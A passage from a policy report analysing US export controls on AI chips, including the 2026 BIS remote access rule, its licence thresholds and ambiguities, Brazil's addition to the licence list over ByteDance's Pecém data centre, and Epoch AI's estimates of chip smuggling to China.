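Some people who oppose selling leading-edge chips to China could still accept renting them, because the chips never enter the country and the customer can lose access to them. American pressure has already ended some rentals. Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. The Journal reported in 2026 that some Southeast Asian operators wrote clauses into their Chinese contracts letting them cut off service if export controls changed. Operators can then rent the chips to other customers. Aolani signed the San Francisco company FriendliAI in September and wants American firms to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. American companies that struggle to build data centres at home could end up using computing power that investors funded for Chinese customers.

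Nvidia says the export rules were designed to let operators build clouds outside the restricted countries, and that those clouds will bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. It argues that controls have already given the Chinese market to foreign competitors, and that restricting rentals would repeat the mistake across Asia.

Rentals are also easier to monitor than sales, because a cloud operator knows who is paying and how many chips the customer uses. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

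The record in Malaysia does little to support that last argument. In the hard-drive case, the data centre knew its customer was Chinese and asked the customer to appear Malaysian. Companies that provide only the building may know little about who uses the servers. Nvidia caps the Chinese share of an operator's business at 49 per cent, so an operator that grows 25-fold can rent 25 times as many chips to Chinese firms without exceeding the cap. Washington could have required better reporting, but for most of this period it did not, and the Malaysian government had nothing to pass on.

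Access can be cut off, but that stops only future training. The hard-drive developer finished its model about three months after arriving, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are in China. The November rule gives operators with Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, about as long as the developer needed. These objections matter most to people who want to preserve a lead in frontier models.

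Industry officials told the Journal that if rentals ended abruptly, small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China, where Washington could no longer cut off access to them.

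## Writing a rule for rented computing power

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Trump administration's remote access rule, is meant to restrict the offshore rentals that earlier controls left open. The military rationale in its preamble is that rented computing power can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

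It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect on publication and BIS collects comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The duties fall on the companies that sell and operate the chips, and the Chinese customer does not apply for anything.

### Who needs a licence

A supplier now needs a licence to send leading-edge chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule identifies Chinese companies by the same headquarters test as the 2023 controls. That test also covers companies from Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under a US arms embargo.

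The cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance is a simple case. Aivres, which was to supply the servers, would now need a licence to ship them because it would know that ByteDance would use them.

An operator might instead buy chips to serve Japanese companies, then rent them to ByteDance a year later. Nobody has sold or moved the chips, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and American operators abroad get no exception. Oracle would need a licence to serve Tencent from Batam on that scale, as a Singapore company would. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about these rules, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing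 Power* (2026).

A separate requirement depends only on the destination. Any shipment of leading-edge chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment to BIS. The monthly reports cover the parties and their parents, the product, the quantity and the TPP, according to a second analysis in the National Law Review (2026). A similar requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added these five because of the risk of smuggling, but the change also affects rentals. A Singapore company that wants to serve ByteDance from Johor now has to satisfy both requirements.

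### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS set the threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips in question. It gave no hardware equivalents, but the National Law Review calculated that an operator crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. An operator would need five 72-chip Nvidia racks of B200s or four of B300s.

Most of the rentals in Southeast Asia were far above the threshold. Aolani's 36,000 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, would have come to about 1.3 billion TPP, which is 108 times the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for other rentals, assuming H100s where the type of chip is unknown.

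| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The hard-drive developer's 2,400 or so chips, if H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| Moonshot's proposed 8,000-chip cluster in Europe, if H100s | 127 million | 11 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent's cancelled 100,000-chip lease from Oracle, if H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |
| DayOne's Nusajaya campus, if Chinese firms use all of it | 9.2 billion | 770 |

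A Chinese developer that stayed just under the limit could rent 333 B200s. DePue estimates that the five largest Chinese training runs he examined used an average of about 2,400 Blackwells each, which is 7 to 11 times the threshold, depending on the type of Blackwell. A run that took three months on such a cluster would take roughly two to three years on the permitted number of chips, even if the work divided perfectly, and the model would be long out of date by then. But 333 chips would be enough to adapt an existing model, test ideas on small ones, or serve a modest number of users.

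So the rule does not aim for zero Chinese access. It doesn't cover small rentals, and it allows large ones if BIS approves them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells data-centre companies in allied countries that the rule "does not ban US chips". One practical argument for leaving small rentals alone is that checking every customer who rents a few chips by the hour would cost a great deal and prevent very little.

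The tolerance also has a limited effect on the total, as long as operators cannot split large rentals into small ones. ChinaTalk estimated in November that Chinese firms rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. To keep all of that under the threshold, the firms would have to spread it across nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres.

### One customer or all of them

The rule does not make clear whether the 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. The preamble refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, treats the question as open.

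The effect of the limit depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 700 H100s in the same building, none of them exceeds the limit alone, but together they exceed it nine times over. Counting by customer would suit a policy aimed at frontier training, because ten start-ups with separate clusters cannot train one large model unless they cooperate. Counting all the customers together would suit a policy aimed at limiting China's total computing power.

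BIS dealt more carefully with a customer that splits its rental among several buildings. It adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data over a network as if they were one. Sites need only a digital link to be counted together. According to AnJie Broad, common ownership alone doesn't link them, so two sites in the same group count separately if they run separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

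This definition fits the way developers train large models. Sites that can work together on one run will usually be linked, and unlinked sites are much less useful for training. Unlinked sites are still useful for inference, where each request is independent, so a Chinese company could serve its users from dozens of them, each below the threshold, and the operators might not know about one another.

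### Checking the customers' customers

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. To show that it did not know of any prohibited use, it must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

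If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

That would have changed the hard-drive case, in which the Chinese developer rented through a Malaysian company with an offshore parent. A supplier of new chips to that data centre would now have to find out who owned the parent. An operator that honours confidentiality agreements with its clients may also be unable to buy more Nvidia hardware. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need.

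The system still depends on documents that pass from the customer to the operator to the supplier, and all three make money if the documents are reassuring. Its main advantage is that BIS can now penalise the supplier, often a large company with a lot to lose. Before November, Nvidia faced no penalty if a Malaysian operator kept quiet about its clients.

The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble about a non-Chinese customer that rents chips and then trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. Without such a provision, ByteDance could have hired a Singapore firm to do its training. But supplying models, read literally, could include a French start-up that rents a thousand H100s in Paris and sells a Chinese carmaker access to its chatbot. BIS could narrow this after the comment period.

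Law firms also disagree about companies that have headquarters outside China but are controlled by Chinese investors. The licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and AnJie Broad advises that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders do not by themselves trigger it. Holland & Knight notes that the required checks cover control as well as ownership, and thinks BIS may be interpreting "ultimate parent" more widely than before. Jones Day says the rule covers companies under Chinese ownership or control. The question would arise, for example, if a Chinese AI company moved its headquarters to Singapore.

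### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by 17 February 2027, and that a pending application is not enough. The comment period ends four weeks before that deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the rule first. The 90-day period covers services but not new equipment. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

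Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The threat is vague, perhaps for a legal reason. BIS can claim that an operator makes a new transfer when it switches its chips from Japanese to Chinese customers, but an operator that has served ByteDance since 2024 and continues to do so has made no such switch. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition such an operator would be violating. AnJie Broad thinks BIS might still treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use, which could lead to fines or a place on the Entity List.

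If loss of future supply is the main penalty, it will work best on growing companies. Aolani wants American customers and will need Nvidia's next chips to attract them. A small operator with only Chinese customers and no plans to expand has much less to lose, because the chips it already has will keep running.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, a customer might have signed a contract in October for servers that the operator had not yet switched on.

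### The exemption for recommendation software

The new data-centre requirement does not apply to computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. Such a system may only rank, filter or suggest content, not generate it. BIS says that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as others, but the supplier must still report the arrangement to the agency.

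The exemption could cover a lot of hardware, including any that ByteDance uses at DayOne's sites to recommend videos. Without an exemption, the rule would have made it harder to run a video app for users outside China, with little benefit to American security.

A chip that ranks videos in the afternoon can train a language model at night. The exemption would then no longer apply, but BIS might not find out, because it gets only a filing. ByteDance and, to some extent, the operator have the evidence of what the chips are doing. An operator that only rents out a building may see just the electricity use. BIS could require usage records as a condition of the exemption, which would be less burdensome than abolishing it.

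The word "exclusively" in the definition may also cause trouble for honest users. Companies increasingly build generative features into shopping and video apps, and a system that both ranked products and wrote their descriptions would presumably lose the exemption. Dechert adds that other licence requirements may still apply, so a Singapore operator that buys new chips to run ByteDance's recommendations in Johor would need a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia.

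### Rentals inside the United States

The rule's wording does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently rent 36,000 B200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence. This is odd for a rule whose stated concern is Chinese companies' use of American computing power, since models trained in Virginia would be just as good as models trained on the same chips abroad.

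Supporters of the rule can reply that rentals in the United States are the easiest for the government to find and stop. The data centres are under American law, American prosecutors can demand their records, and the chips stay in the country. Many American operators would probably end a large Chinese lease if officials asked, as Oracle did with Tencent's lease in Southeast Asia. American AI companies also compete hard for domestic capacity, so Chinese customers might struggle to rent much of it.

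Those are good reasons to worry less about the gap, but they depend on informal pressure and a tight market. The gap has no obvious benefit for a government that wants to limit Chinese training. It exists because BIS was working with a law about exports.

### Case-by-case decisions without stated criteria

BIS will review data-centre applications case by case, but the rule doesn't list any factors for those decisions. For licences for the five countries, BIS said it will consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The January 2026 policy on H200s was more specific still, limiting volume and requiring laboratory tests.

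Case-by-case review of rentals could let most of the capacity in Johor continue under licence, or it could produce a series of refusals. Using the same approach for sales, BIS approved about a quarter of the AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China. Operators and banks cannot predict the decisions on rentals, and Dechert warns lenders that licensing problems can reduce both an operator's income and the value of its chips as collateral. That uncertainty alone may stop a loan, which would make the rule stricter in practice than its text.

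BIS has some reason to keep the criteria open. It has never licensed rentals before, and Chinese companies could arrange their contracts to fit a published formula. It could still use the comment period to publish a few basic expectations, such as a maximum share for each Chinese customer or a duty to keep usage records.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's attitude toward the rule adds to the doubt, because its officials will decide the applications. Its press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

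### The claim that much of this was already illegal

Besides adding a new requirement, BIS asserts in the preamble that its 2023 headquarters rule has always covered two kinds of indirect supply: exports in which a Chinese company is the real purchaser, and exports to a data centre where a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of the computing power. The preamble also advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves.

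The two tests catch different rentals, as these examples for a single Chinese company show.

| The company uses | New threshold | 2023 control, as BIS interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 400 of 500 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

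The second row shows that even a small data centre needs a licence if it works mainly for one Chinese company. The last row matters more, because BIS presumes that it will refuse applications under the 2023 control but reviews those under the new threshold case by case. If BIS applies its interpretation consistently, the largest dedicated clusters will face the stricter test, and the policy for them will be much closer to zero access than the new section suggests.

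Nvidia limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of a cloud partner's services, apparently to stay under the halfway mark. But the limit applies to the partner's whole business, while BIS looks at each data centre. An operator could therefore meet Nvidia's limit and still give ByteDance a data centre of its own.

Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) assertions about past rentals "contestable", and there are good reasons to contest them. The industry mostly believed that renting was lawful, and BIS knew about the rentals. The rules also changed. BIS (2026) explained in guidance that May that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from its original section to a new worldwide requirement in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, so a company could reasonably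 have been unsure which text applied to it.

The May guidance also allowed data centres that might have received chips without a proper licence to keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). Less than six months later, BIS was inviting such companies to report themselves. An operator in Johor that now applies for a licence to keep serving ByteDance will have to describe its existing business. If ByteDance uses most of the site, the application may amount to an admission of a violation, which gives some operators a reason not to apply.

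BIS's interpretation gives the government bargaining power, because officials can overlook old shipments for operators that cooperate and pursue operators that do not. The interpretation would be harder to defend as a basis for large fines against companies that relied on what BIS had told them.

### Whether BIS has the authority

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies built their compliance systems on BIS's earlier view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access itself, issue licences for it and impose penalties.

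The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

As WilmerHale points out, BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. BIS then issued a rule without that power. An opponent in court would ask why the agency had sought an authority it now says it already had.

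The government's best answer is that the rule regulates chips. BIS has long required licences for goods that are harmless in themselves when it objects to how the buyer will use them, and its first chip controls, in 2022, applied this principle to Chinese supercomputers. BIS makes a similar decision when it refuses to let a B200 go to a data centre because of the data centre's customers. The preamble calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

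That argument is strong for new shipments and weaker for chips already abroad. When Nvidia sells a rack to Aolani, there is plainly an export or re-export to regulate. When Aolani signs a new customer for a rack it has owned for two years, only data crosses a border. BIS calls this a transfer because the use has changed. The 90-day deadline goes further, since it covers operators whose use has not changed. A court could uphold the rule for new shipments and strike it down for those operators.

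Passing the bill would settle most of this. Because it would regulate access as well as movement, it could also let BIS deal with rentals inside the United States. Without the bill, operators may still comply, since companies that need American chips have good reason not to sue the US government.

### The country caps that came before

The remote access rule formally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, which took a very different approach to limiting Chinese access. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion Rule in President Biden's last week in office. It would have sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that many of them could import. It would also have controlled the unpublished parameters of the most advanced models.

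The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a set of questions and answers how it would count chips towards the caps. Each licence it approved would use up part of the host country's allowance of TPP. A data-centre company that met certain security standards could apply for "national" status and receive its own allowance in that country. Chips for companies with "universal" status would not count against any country. Customers could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s and more than twice the new threshold.

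A cap on chip shipments to Malaysia would have limited Chinese rentals there without BIS having to identify the renters. BIS could have enforced it by adding up shipments, which is far easier than tracing a customer's owners through an offshore holding company. But the cap would have applied to a Malaysian bank as much as to ByteDance, and chips shipped under it could still have served Chinese customers unless BIS attached conditions. The remote access rule puts its burden on the business that Washington objects to, but BIS needs to know much more about customers to enforce it.

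The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from the chip industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The allies' complaint was understandable, because a measure aimed at China would have rationed chips to their own companies. The administration promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one, while data centres in Johor kept expanding. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review pointed out that it had dropped the old rule before the new one was ready.

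The new rule retains a small part of the old approach by requiring licences for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the White House, and in the preamble Washington threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. If Chinese customers move their rentals to unlisted countries, Washington may keep extending the list until it has rebuilt much of the worldwide licence system it rescinded in the same document.

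## Brazil, where Nvidia and Chinese firms both build

Brazil is the only country on the new five-country licence list outside Southeast Asia, where Chinese firms rent most of their known foreign computing power. ByteDance is building a data centre in Brazil that will be its largest outside China. The Brazilian government plans to buy one AI supercomputer from Chinese companies and expects to buy another from Nvidia. If the US limits chip exports to Brazil strictly, American companies could lose a customer, but looser limits could let ByteDance get those chips.

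### ByteDance's data centre at Pecém

The site is in an export processing zone, an industrial area with special rules for exporters, at the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. *Dona do TikTok tem data center em obras no Ceará* (Souza, 2026) reports that Brazil wastes clean electricity because it has too few transmission lines, and that the government wants data centres to buy the surplus wind and solar power, most of which comes from the north-east. Companies plan to invest more than 560 billion reais (about $108 billion) in data centres across the country. The Anacé, an indigenous people near Pecém, have led protests against the data centres because they fear that cooling the servers will exhaust local water supplies.

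Omnia, owned by the Brazilian investment firm Pátria Investimentos, is developing the site for ByteDance with the energy company Casa dos Ventos. The project involves staged investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $39 billion), including 108 billion for high-technology equipment by 2035, according to Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*. The first phase should open in 2027. It will have a capacity of 300 megawatts and cost about $10 billion, and ByteDance is already looking for a developer for a larger second phase, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美AI新出口管制措施影响字节巴西数据中心项目融资*. ByteDance expects 15 flights of equipment a month, including advanced chips, according to Veja's *Restrições dos EUA a chips ameaçam data center bilionário do TikTok*.

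The number of chips is not public. If the first phase has as much computing power per megawatt as the first two buildings at Nusajaya, in Johor, it could run about 210,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad. The real number could be much lower, because ByteDance says it is not building the site to train AI. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) reports that the company said earlier in 2026 that the servers would support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil. ByteDance did not reply when Veja asked what the systems would do and whether the first phase depended on American licences.

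### One supercomputer from Huawei, one probably from Nvidia

On 20 August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government announced 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) for AI, Ayres reported for Reuters. Of this, 1.3 billion reais will pay for a supercomputing project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. Brazil wants to use the project mainly to develop large language models. The agreement with the two companies starts in July 2027.

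The other billion will go to a supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte, another windy, sunny north-eastern state. The government will choose the supplier by tender, and officials expect Nvidia to win. They want the machine running by the end of 2027 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful for AI. That ranking is doubtful, because at the price per chip in Aolani's plan for ByteDance, the budget would buy about 2,800 B200s, compared with 36,000 in that Malaysian cluster.

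The government explained the split by saying, "The strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country". Brazilian researchers will have to learn two sets of software and will not be able to pool the machines, according to The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026). But a change in American export rules could stop only one of the machines.

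Brazil has had reasons to want that protection. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures that the US National Security Agency had spied on Brazil's president damaged trust in American technology, and in July 2025 Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. But *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation*, a Brookings commentary from later that year, describes Lula's government as equally wary of relying on China. It argues that Washington could reduce Chinese influence by offering Brazil technology on practical terms.

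### Why BIS put Brazil on the list

BIS added all five countries because of concerns about diversion, according to the rule text quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). But Queiroz notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion in Brazil.

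The business magazine Exame (2026) attributes the decision to the rapid spread of data centres in Brazil and to Huawei's cloud business there. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List; Correction* shows that Huawei Cloud Brazil had its own entry on the Entity List by 2022, so Washington already regarded that business as a concern. The spread of data centres and Huawei's presence could both make diversion easier, but neither shows that it happened.

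The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives the Pecém project as the most likely reason for the listing. This explanation fits the evidence better than smuggling does, although BIS has not confirmed it.

Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's top executive for Latin America, denies that smugglers have used the region as a route to China. In Patrick's *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*, Aguiar says that unknown companies in countries where Nvidia has never done business ask for large quantities of chips. Nvidia asks what the chips are for and where the data centre is, requests documents to prove it, and refuses to sell if the answers are poor. Aguiar has an obvious interest in saying this, but BIS has published no Brazilian case that contradicts him.

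Those questions would do little to limit Chinese use at Pecém. The project has a real building, a known developer and a public purpose, so anyone buying chips for it could answer them all. Nvidia's checks, as Aguiar describes them, are useful for finding a buyer who plans to resell chips, but ByteDance plans to use the chips at Pecém.

### What changes for each buyer

The requirement covers leading-edge chips, computers that contain them and some related software, according to Exame's *EUA incluem Brasil em regra para chips de IA; entenda* (2026). Its effect depends mainly on who receives these products.

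| Recipient in Brazil | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company or university with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence for each transaction |
| Subsidiary of an American cloud company | No licence | No licence, but the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
| Omnia, if it buys chips and rents them to ByteDance | No licence, as the industry understood the rules | Licence |
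| ByteDance, if it buys the chips itself | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Unchanged |

The last row follows from the headquarters rule, which CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. The listing therefore changed very little for a ByteDance subsidiary that wanted to own leading-edge chips in Ceará, though it did affect Brazilian buyers.

The Brazilian Association of Software Companies (ABES), which represents about 2,000 firms, told Exame that the rule could create unequal competition with subsidiaries of American companies. A Brazilian cloud provider now has to apply to Washington and wait, while Amazon can install the same chips for the same customers once its supplier has arranged the reporting. ABES also expects higher costs and less investment, and worries about universities and research centres. The 12 million TPP threshold is part of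 the separate rule on data centres, so it would not exempt a university that wanted one powerful server.

BIS has a reason to treat American companies differently, since it can more easily demand their records and punish them. But an American company can still rent its chips to a Chinese one, as Oracle's lease to Tencent shows. BIS relies on the data-centre requirement to catch such rentals by American companies, and it could do the same for Brazilian ones without requiring a licence for all their chips.

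Queiroz notes that the rule makes no distinction for public institutions, so the Brazilian government could find the money for its supercomputer, choose Nvidia and still have to wait for BIS, as a private buyer would.

### Brazil's response

The US measure caused no great concern inside the government, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. The government said that the measure was "not a prohibition" but a requirement for authorisation, and that it could not yet judge the effect on imports. It set up a task force under the industry minister, Márcio Elias Rosa, and the public management minister, Esther Dweck. Officials recognise that the United States has broad control over the supply of these chips, but they have not ruled out negotiating with Washington or contesting the restrictions.

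ABES wants the government to offer Washington cooperation on export controls. This may be more useful than a protest, because BIS considers such cooperation when it decides on licences. Brazil could, for example, require a permit to send leading-edge chips out of the country, as Malaysia does. Brazil could also get a worse classification in the American export control system if it does nothing about evasion, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

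### Whether the recommender exemption helps Pecém

TikTok depends on software that chooses videos, and the remote access rule exempts computing power used only for this kind of software. Ximenes reports that Bloomberg suggested ByteDance might avoid the restrictions through an exemption for the cheaper technology that social media companies usually use. Veja disagrees, because ByteDance's suppliers would still need permission to bring the chips into Brazil.

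Veja is right about the text, since the exemption does not cover the separate requirement for the five listed countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). A non-Chinese operator might be able to use the exemption in Finland, where ByteDance has also booked capacity. If BIS did have Pecém in mind, listing Brazil was therefore an effective way to deny the project an exemption it might otherwise have used.

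The older controls are also an obstacle. In January 2026 Brazilian authorities allowed ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary to take full ownership of ExportData Company I, the project company in the export zone, according to O Povo's *TikTok recebe 2ª autorização para assumir hub de cinco data centers*. If that company buys the servers, the headquarters rule applies. Omnia could buy them instead, but ByteDance will presumably use nearly all of Pecém, far above the 50% share at which BIS says its 2023 controls apply. Either way, BIS would presumptively deny licenses for chips as powerful as the B200.

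ByteDance could equip the site with weaker chips that need no licence, which might be enough for recommendations. Or Nvidia could apply for a licence and point out that BIS itself considers recommendation software less dangerous. BIS could then approve a fixed number of chips on condition that Omnia provides usage records. Someone who wants zero access would still object, because the chips could also train models and American inspectors would rarely be there.

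The uncertainty has already delayed a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia. BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander and two Chinese banks began offering shares of it to other lenders around September and hoped to finish in November. After Washington announced the rule, some banks that had approved the loan internally put their commitments on hold and will have to reassess the risks. Work on the site continues, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

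### The risk of helping Huawei and the risk of supplying ByteDance

People who favour open sales fear that licences will drive countries like Brazil to Huawei. The Huawei and iFlytek project is weak evidence for this, because Brazil announced it three months before BIS listed the country. Brazil was spreading its risk, and it still expected to buy the other machine from Nvidia. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips for China, which limits how much it can offer Brazil.

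The listing could still change later decisions. Nvidia now needs American permission to deliver its machine, so a slow answer could leave Brazil with only the Chinese one. The Huawei project also carries legal risk, since the government has not addressed whether American restrictions on the company affect it, as The Next Web notes. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, writes that the American policy may make strategic sense but turns a commercial relationship into a permanent process of political authorisation. Antonelli, a director of a Brazilian institute, accepts the security argument, so the complaint is not confined to people who favour China.

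Losing goodwill in Brazil could also hurt the United States outside the chip market. Brazil has one of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, whose supply China has used to pressure Washington. Brookings suggests that American investment in Brazilian mining could help reduce US dependence on China for these minerals.

Open sales carry a more immediate risk. Until November, under the industry's reading of the rules, Omnia could have bought B200s and rented them to ByteDance, and a second phase would have increased the total. Selling freely to Brazil without asking who uses the chips would therefore have helped one of China's strongest AI developers. The main safeguard would have been ByteDance's promise not to train models there.

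These risks mostly concern different buyers. The data-centre requirement and the headquarters rule already cover ByteDance, and would still cover it if BIS took Brazil off the list, apart from the recommender exemption. The listing burdens every non-American buyer, including those with no Chinese customers.

BIS should arguably check those buyers too. The Chinese developer that sent hard drives to Malaysia had first registered a local company with Malaysian directors, and someone could do the same in Brazil. A licence application gives BIS a chance to find out who is behind such a company before the chips arrive. This is worth some delay, though probably less for a public university than for a new firm with an offshore parent.

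Lenders may make any delay more expensive. Banks in Indonesia have questioned whether the cloud company Zankore can legally import chips, and Zankore has not yet drawn on a loan of up to $3.1 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia is one of the companies developing Zankore. If Brazilian cloud firms have the same problem, they could lose projects to American competitors even when BIS would eventually have approved their chips.

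BIS could reduce the damage by deciding quickly on buyers whose users it can identify. If Nvidia wins the tender in Rio Grande do Norte, Brazil will be a good test of whether it does, because the buyer is a government, the site is known, and the likely users are Brazilian researchers.

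## Smuggling and the limits of enforcement

Licence requirements affect only sellers who obey them. BIS has to find the others to stop them, and much of the trade goes undetected. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

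### From documented cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. One was to count chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China, using indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025.

| Alleged source | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers sold to a Southeast Asian company | 141,000 | Three people charged, none convicted |
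| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 111,000 | Under investigation, no charges announced |
| Aperia, another Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty to fraud |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Smaller cases | about 18,000 | Various |
| Total | about 282,000 | |

Hao Global and its founder admitted in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Most of the other cases are still allegations, and two of them make up almost 90 per cent of the total.

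Epoch AI discounts these figures because some reports may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that smugglers diverted between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that they may have diverted none of Megaspeed's chips. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered, which is close to the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smuggled shipments are easier to discover afterward than to stop, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments.

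The range is wide largely because the detection rate is a guess. Suppose 150,000 of the documented H100-equivalents actually reached China. If investigators and journalists found 80 per cent of the trade, the total would be about 190,000, but if they found only 10 per cent, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. This method alone gives a median of 530,000.

For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by the number each sells. Newspaper reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed a range of 38 to 150. A dealer might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who go around the dealers, Epoch AI got a median estimate of 700,000. It then averaged the results of the two methods.

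The two results are close but not fully independent, because both rely heavily on journalists and probably count some of the same chips. Averaging them also narrows the range, which may make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, but about half of those smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells. An enforcement agency that counted only chips would have missed most of the increase in computing power.

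### Customs records that do not match

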